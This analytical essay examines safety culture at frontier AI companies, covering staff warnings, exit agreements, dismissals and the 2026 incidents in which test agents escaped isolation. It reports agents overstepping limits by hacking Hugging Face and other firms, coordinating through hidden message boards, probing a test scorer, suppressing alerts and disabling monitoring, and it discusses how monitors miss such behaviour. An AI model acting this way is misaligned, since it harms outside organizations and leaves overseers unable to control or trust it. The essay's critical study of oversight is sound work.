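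These messages avoid two weaknesses of resignation essays. The employees wrote them before anyone knew how the tests would turn out, and they were trying to change a decision rather than persuade the public. Their warning also went directly to executives, so middle managers didn't block it. But executives at a large company receive many warnings, and the published messages don't show how many other warnings executives ignored without any harm.

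Staff with quite different concerns had the same trouble with launches. Ali and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to get attention for ethics in companies organized around product launches. Managers made this harder by setting numerical goals, because ethical harm is difficult to quantify. Staff who raised a problem late in development risked being seen as holding up the product.

Publicity could also help staff. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury, 2021) reports interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organizations, many of whom said their companies mostly acted on responsible AI after damaging press coverage or other outside pressure. This fits the American safety inspectors' experience with press releases, and it gives staff an obvious reason to go to a journalist when their managers won't listen.

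### Pressure from rivals

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. His account is unusual because it compares two companies from the inside. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". By his account, they think the world is safer if they stay ahead because no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, OpenAI loses more concerns at the first stage and Anthropic loses more at the last.

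Two of his colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered a request for comment on Coxon's posts, but that Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed" when the two conflict.

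Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, made a similar argument about the whole industry. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" and warned that even a company that wanted to be careful would face rivals who cut corners. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes this pressure, and testimony like Adler's shows that people inside the companies feel it. It can't show that the pressure is unavoidable, though, because a belief that rivals will cut corners can keep a company racing whether or not it is true, as fear of a German bomb did in the Manhattan Project.

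Some staff have tried to solve the problem for all companies at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to stop alone, which answers the usual objection to a pause. Signing a letter with so many others also takes less courage than resigning, because a company can hardly punish them all.

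### Exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company and never to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox, Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the clause on shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't enforce the agreements, and it later let Kokotajlo keep his shares.

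Anthropic had a milder version. In July 2024 one of its founders confirmed that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. He said the company had recognized that the clauses conflicted with its mission, had begun removing them, and would let former staff who had signed them speak.

A former employee who said nothing critical about OpenAI before May 2024 may have been satisfied, or may have kept quiet because the agreements put several years' pay at risk. The rise in public complaints after that month is weak evidence that the culture got worse then, because some people could speak for the first time.

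In June 2024, thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report crimes, and many of AI's dangers weren't yet illegal. The signers wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also had an anonymous hotline, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted, but the company ran it, and the signers also wanted to be able to report to people outside the company.

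### What staff may publish

Staff can also raise concerns in research papers, if their employer lets them publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more control over what researchers could publish about AGI risks. Brundage gave a gentler account when he left. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, but wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on everything he thought important. In his case, publicity made the company more secretive, because a frank paper is riskier for a company that the press watches closely.

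The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers and required authors to convince more people before publishing. Staff also said the lab had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because the paper might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses and said it published them under a policy of warning the affected company first. Most of these limits seem intended to protect ideas from rivals, but outsiders can't check a safety result that a company doesn't publish. At Bell Labs, physicists caught Schön's fraud by comparing graphs he had published.

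### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures. After they denied this in an open letter on October 8, OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

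Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was examining that summer's break-in at the Hugging Face platform. Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says that she opened an executive's email by accident, because of a fault in OpenAI's systems, and reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) is the source of these details. It is a commentary, and its three authors include people who help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral. The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, and they worry that it will retreat from a recent safety commitment. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies both.

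Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it means. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, made this point publicly. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought the kind of information was crucial to judging whether such a damaging step was justified. A company might have good reason to dismiss someone for giving an outsider details of a new training method, but much less reason if they shared only the results of a safety test.

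The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that their former colleagues are now afraid to do things that were normal a week earlier, and don't know what is allowed. Morrison and Milliken described the same mechanism in colleagues who blame a missed promotion on an objection. OpenAI could reduce the fear without reversing the dismissals by writing down exactly what its staff may share with outside evaluators.

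The letter is also some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. Korbak and colleagues write that until then they could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to draw on outside experts. Having just lost their jobs, they had little reason to flatter OpenAI. They did have a reason to make its past look better than its present, but their praise is consistent with French-Owen's report that the people he met there were trying to do the right thing.

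### Models that never leave the company

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Of these, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

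The reasons they gave were mostly commercial. In twelve interviews, people mentioned the advantage of not giving competitors a powerful tool. In ten, they pointed out that a company short of computing power has to choose between using a model to serve customers and using it to speed up its own research. As a reason to release models, people in ten interviews mentioned money, since companies that need new funding have to show investors growing revenue. A short funding horizon could therefore have one benefit, because it pushes companies to release models, which outsiders can then test. A company with patient backers can more easily keep its best model to itself.

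The sample is small and may not be typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 14% took part, some on the recommendation of earlier participants. Even if the twenty had been a random sample, the share expecting secrecy could be between 27% and 73%. Field and colleagues also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the answers into categories, which makes the counts somewhat less certain.

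Events have since given the prediction some support. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and generating data but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely builds. By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. They gave safety as the main reason, which had come up in only six of the 2025 interviews, partly as a worry about what others would do with a released model.

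One researcher in the study thought that internal use was a big risk in itself, because people outside the company have less information. Staff testimony would matter more than it does now if only employees used a model. A customer may discover that a released model turns off its logs, but outsiders depend on an employee to report this if the model is only used internally.

### Do the bosses know?

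Marks wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they are. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon similarly described executives who sound sensible in the press and express fear in private. But several of the people who spoke to Mills in November said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

The disagreement affects which remedy would help. If executives have lost touch, staff concerns aren't reaching them, and a direct line to the chief executive or fewer management layers might help some get through. If executives are already more worried than their staff, they would learn little from a better channel. The remedy would then have to make it feasible for them to act on their worries, for example through a rule that also binds their rivals. Both descriptions may be accurate, since an executive can fear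 superintelligence in general and still not know that a particular team's monitoring broke last week.

At OpenAI, some of the distance may be a matter of belief. In an April 2026 investigation, The New Yorker drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked there. According to Tech Brew's summary, the magazine argued that OpenAI systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. When the magazine asked why so many safety researchers had left, Altman said that his "vibes don't really fit" much traditional AI safety work, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This supports Westrum's view that culture follows the leader more than the organizational form. But Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so he has an interest in how people read his old notes.

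### How far to trust people who leave

People who leave aren't typical employees, since someone who thinks the company handles warnings well has little reason to resign over safety. French-Owen's essay is one of the few detailed favorable accounts. Defenders of OpenAI raised this problem in 2024. In a discussion on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, one writer argued that the evidence against the company came mostly from people who had just lost an internal power struggle, and that Leike wasn't a credible source. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, which gives skeptics another reason to doubt his account. People who lose an argument over resources can still be right about it, but they rarely present the other side's strongest case.

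Anonymous sources have the same problem, and readers can't check their interests. If OpenAI and Anthropic employ 10,000 people between them, two dozen is about 0.25% of the staff, so a good reporter could find that many worried people even if 99% were content. The 1,300 signatures on the July letter are better evidence that the worry is widespread. But people who disagree with a letter don't sign it, and the signers endorsed a policy for the industry rather than a complaint about their own employer.

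Selection bias also distorts comparisons between companies. If one employee in a thousand writes a critical essay each year, a company with 5,000 staff produces five a year and Safe Superintelligence, with about fifty, produces one every twenty years. The lack of testimony from small or secretive companies is therefore almost no evidence about their culture. The large number of complaints about OpenAI also does not prove that it is worse than Google DeepMind or DeepSeek, whose staff may be happier, more discreet or more afraid.

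Money can bias testimony in both directions. 爱范儿 relays a suggestion from a reader of Robinson's essay that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This is a fair request, because employees who still hold shares risk lowering their value by speaking, while those who have sold can speak freely. The people who speak may therefore mostly be those who can afford the loss. Hubinger and Marks spoke two months before Anthropic's stock listing, when bad publicity could have hurt their employer and probably themselves. That makes them more credible, unless the skeptics are right that talk of extinction is advertising for a very powerful product.

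The same complaints recur. OpenAI staff described launches taking priority over safety work in 2024 and again in 2026, and staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic have described pressure from competitors. These accounts aren't fully independent, because Leike, Coxon and Korbak have each worked at both companies, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. People who know each other and read the same essays may describe different events in the same words.

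The two academic interview studies are more useful than their age suggests. Their participants worked at many companies, mostly on preventing unfair or harmful products rather than runaway AI. They still described the same obstacles as staff who worry about runaway AI: launches took priority over their concerns, managers acted after bad press, and reorganizations broke up their work. The participants are not typical employees, because people whose job is to raise objections meet more resistance than most. But two groups with such different worries are unlikely to have invented the same obstacles.

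Staff testimony, like internal documents, contains little about problems that nobody noticed or dared to raise. Even if most problems went unreported for these reasons, nearly all public complaints would be about managers who didn't listen or didn't act.

### What a staff survey would have to ask

A survey of a random sample of staff could correct much of this. Existing surveys mostly ask about the technology. In a 2022 survey Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 5%. A staff survey could instead ask about specific events, such as what happened the last time someone at the company reported a strange test result. Respondents would find it harder to answer such questions based on a general mood, and the company's records could confirm some of the answers.

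| Stage | What to ask | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | In the past six months, did you see a model do something you couldn't explain? Could you open the files you needed to find out why? | File permissions, and faults planted in tests |
| Raising | Did you tell anyone who could do something about it? If not, why not? | Tickets and hotline reports |
| Hearing | Who answered you, and after how many days? | Dated replies |
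| Acting | What changed? Did a release move? | Launch decisions |

The survey would also have to ask about organizational form: how many people are on the respondent's team, how many managers stand between them and the launch decision, how many days remain until an announced date, roughly what their shares are worth and which agreements they have signed. Researchers could then compare teams inside one company, where the owner, the chief executive and the founders' beliefs are the same for everyone. If staff within two weeks of a launch withheld 30% of their concerns and staff further away withheld 20%, that would be much better evidence about deadlines than any comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 290 people with a concern in each group, which only a large company could supply. At a company of fifty, the answers about team and tenure would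 also identify the respondents.

Nonresponse is a serious problem in staff surveys. If 60% of the sample responds and 30% of those say that a manager ignored their concern, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. An outside organization would probably get more answers than the company's own personnel department, especially if it never showed the company individual replies. The survey should also include contractors and people who left in the past two years. If managers ignored the concerns of 100 employees and 60 of them quit, a survey of current staff could find at most 40.

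The company would have to agree to publish the results before seeing them. In 2016, Boeing asked its certification staff about undue pressure, but the public learned their answers only after two Boeing planes had crashed.

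## What the incidents of 2026 show about the companies

AI companies seldom reveal how they handled a particular warning. But in the summer of 2026, several had to explain publicly how models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. Their accounts describe the models in detail and the people monitoring those models more briefly.

### What people at OpenAI knew

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with software tools. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had designed the tests to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. The agents found ways to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

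The table tracks what the staff did rather than what the agents did. It draws on two OpenAI documents from 2026, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents going online without permission | OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told |
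| June 27 | After an alert, responders found that agents in a security test were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | After a server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the server offline and closed the gaps they knew about |
| July 7 | The leaders of the response were unaware of the message board | Security tests resumed |
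| July 11–13 | OpenAI didn't notice the break-in at Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to connect the attack to their own tests | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI was still investigating | Told the public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, KQED reported. The company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

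People at OpenAI noticed the problem about eight weeks before the public heard of it, and again two weeks before the break-in. Responders saw the message board on June 27, but eight days later the leaders handling a related incident still didn't know it existed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid it, so this looks like structural secrecy. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

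On July 5 people with authority heard about part of the problem, and they acted within hours. But they repaired the server without finding out what the agents had been doing with it, much as the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study fixed a failure and carried on. The repair also happened to wipe the message board. Tests resumed two days later, and the next day agents were online again and had built a new board.

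The delay also did a kind of harm that has no equivalent in the shuttle program, where continued flights did not make the O-rings more likely to leak. OpenAI kept training models while agents could use the message board, and later found that training had rewarded some of their unauthorized cooperation. The agents that built the new board in July came from a model trained during that period. A company that keeps training models without addressing a warning sign may be teaching the next model to repeat the behavior more often.

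OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these tests. Two employees had told executives something close to this in emails earlier that year. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. An alert also might not have been enough, since the alert on June 27 worked but the test continued.

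As with the shuttle, it is easy to be unfair to the person who gave that advice, because OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its on-call staff dismissed that month or how many of those were harmless.

### What outsiders could examine

Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. The only outside investigation it invited into the agents' behavior was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

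The investigators' remit didn't include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so their report can't explain why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators wrote that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and emphasis.

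California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and had a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." No court has ruled on these allegations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

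"Ignored or missed" covers two failures that need different remedies. Better monitoring helps a company that misses signs, but it does little for one that sees them and carries on. OpenAI's own timeline includes both failures. Staff saw the message board in June and carried on, and they missed the break-in in July.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all these cases. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. As with the nurses' drug errors, a company that looks harder will find more. According to Boone, the suit notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, a kind of case that would be familiar to the engineer with the eleven odd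 runs.

If the case goes to trial, the state may obtain the messages staff exchanged in May and June. These would be much better evidence about OpenAI's culture than either side's summary, as internal documents were in Bilott's lawsuit against DuPont.

### Similar failures at four companies

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. After reading about OpenAI's, it had reviewed more than 141,000 records of security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The tests had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, although the models had been told they had no access.

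In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting records for an upcoming outside investigation by METR. For about seven months, nobody at Anthropic had known that one of its models had attacked a real target.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that its July claims, made when it was trying to publish quickly, were too strong. Fast disclosure lets affected companies protect themselves, but the first explanation may be too favorable to the company that writes it.

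Meta confirmed a similar case in August, when CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic have overseers chosen to protect the company's mission, and Google and Meta don't, but all four lost control of a security test. Those overseers couldn't have done much about it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Anthropic's trust can replace directors, but that doesn't help if nobody at the company knows that a test is connected to the internet.

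These incidents weaken the claim that legal form alone protects the public, but they don't prove that legal form makes no difference. Suppose a mission-minded overseer cut a company's yearly chance of such an incident from 90% to 50%. If two companies had such an overseer and two didn't, all four would still have an incident in about one year out of five.

The incidents also do not provide a basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven test runs, each with one model working alone, while OpenAI's one incident involved hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, whereas Anthropic's models found the internet connection already open. The count of Anthropic's incidents also depends on who ran the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case left out of that count, in which the UK AI Security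 Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorized actions.

The companies also differed in how they detected incidents. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. A company that searched a thousand records might truthfully report finding no cases at all. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also listed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which a more secretive company could have withheld.

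A fair comparison of the companies would require the same information from each. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to disclose which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether training had rewarded the behavior. It also wants independent researchers to check whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets these requests. It runs for at least eight weeks and lets staff share confidential information with the investigators.

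### Pauses and a delayed model

A company's sacrifices after a warning are better evidence of its safety culture than its promises are. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, along with models based on it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on the newest models it meant to release, and moved staff to safety and security work. On August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the work had come "at significant cost" but gave no figure. In October, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

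METR's investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to study the agents' records. That was about 16 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so providing the access was no real sacrifice. The delayed training run is stronger evidence, because a frontier company that trains more slowly risks falling behind.

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for slowing down more generally in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, which outside auditors or governments could then enforce. He also said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to.

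Pachocki runs OpenAI's research, so someone with authority clearly shared the concern. Whether he would act on it is less clear, since an essay is easy to write and "for much longer" sets no date. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that, on the day the essay appeared, the company also reported that its research organization was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day a person worked.

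Pachocki responded to this tension by arguing that the best reason to keep building smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. He also believed that OpenAI had to automate its research to stay at the frontier. Many of his peers feel similarly trapped and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Still, the essay may be useful inside OpenAI, because an engineer who asks for a delay can now quote the chief scientist.

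A less flattering explanation for the pauses is that outsiders were watching. On August 4, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Later that month, while preparing a stock listing, OpenAI announced that it would slow development, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24, and OpenAI published its full report two days later.

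OpenAI's earlier conduct gives this explanation some support. In early July, when only insiders knew that agents had taken over a server, the tests stopped for two days. After the attack became public, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models. But by then the agents had also harmed another company, which is a good reason to react more strongly. The harm and the publicity came within about ten days of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which one changed OpenAI's behavior.

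Some of the timing counts against a purely legal motive. OpenAI stopped training the model ten days before the attorneys general wrote. Agentpedia, a secondary source, describes a July 20 post in which OpenAI said it had already paused some internal access to a model after failures during long tasks. The post came the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, though limiting internal access is a fairly small sacrifice.

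The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because the tests it failed were OpenAI's own. A company that cared only about appearances might have released the model and kept quiet about the results. But several states were already examining OpenAI, and Robinson had just resigned and publicly attacked its launches, so another accident would have been unusually damaging to the company.

If OpenAI slowed down because of public pressure, the public still benefited, just as workers did when inspectors publicized violations. The motive matters mostly because it affects what the company will do when attention fades. That motive will be easier to judge after a busy launch that no attorney general is investigating.

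### A few people and thousands of agents

Once agents do much of the work, headcount and the number of management layers are a poor guide to how much work needs watching. At OpenAI's reported rate, 100 researchers would produce 410 days of work each day, but only 100 people would be there to notice and report problems. Even in a company of fifty, a chief executive who knows every employee could be unaware of what the company's agents did overnight.

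Hundreds of employees could hardly have attacked another company for two and a half days without word getting out. If each of 700 people had a 1% chance of telling an outsider, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody would talk would be less than one in a thousand. Some of OpenAI's agents did recognize that the attack was wrong. A few refused to take part, and others objected on the message board, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any that alerted its staff.

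The agents also weren't independent, because many were copies of the same model and read the same messages. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. People in the smoke-filled room experiment also took their cue from others who knew no more than they did. OpenAI is now training agents to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which might alert staff earlier.

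Agents leave much better records than people, who rarely write down their reasoning as they work, but reading all of those records is hard. To get through 70,000 messages during their six days at OpenAI, the three investigators would each have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They also had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

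Anthropic had 481 million records, which a simple scan reduced to 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 750 years to review those at ten minutes each. A thorough study by AI is expensive too. METR's credits come to about $300 for each of the 1,300 records, and at that price the 9.2 million would cost almost $3 billion. Companies can therefore afford to study only a small share of their records closely, and they need some way to choose which ones.

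AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the models they check. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the records of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated and raised no alarm. A second chain of managers has the same weakness if it shares a boss and a bonus scheme with the first. Pachocki also warned that reading models' reasoning is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Other safeguards, such as keeping tests offline, don't depend on a reviewer's judgment. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

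People still have to decide what to do about an alert. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof was the reverse on June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also writing down who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

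Such a rule only works with enough staff. Suppose monitors check 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert for one in a thousand. Reviewing those 100 false alarms at 30 minutes each would take more than six people working full days. OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends a test if nobody answers an alert. This would help if the responder is asleep, but not if the responder has seen forty false alarms that week and dismisses the next one without looking.
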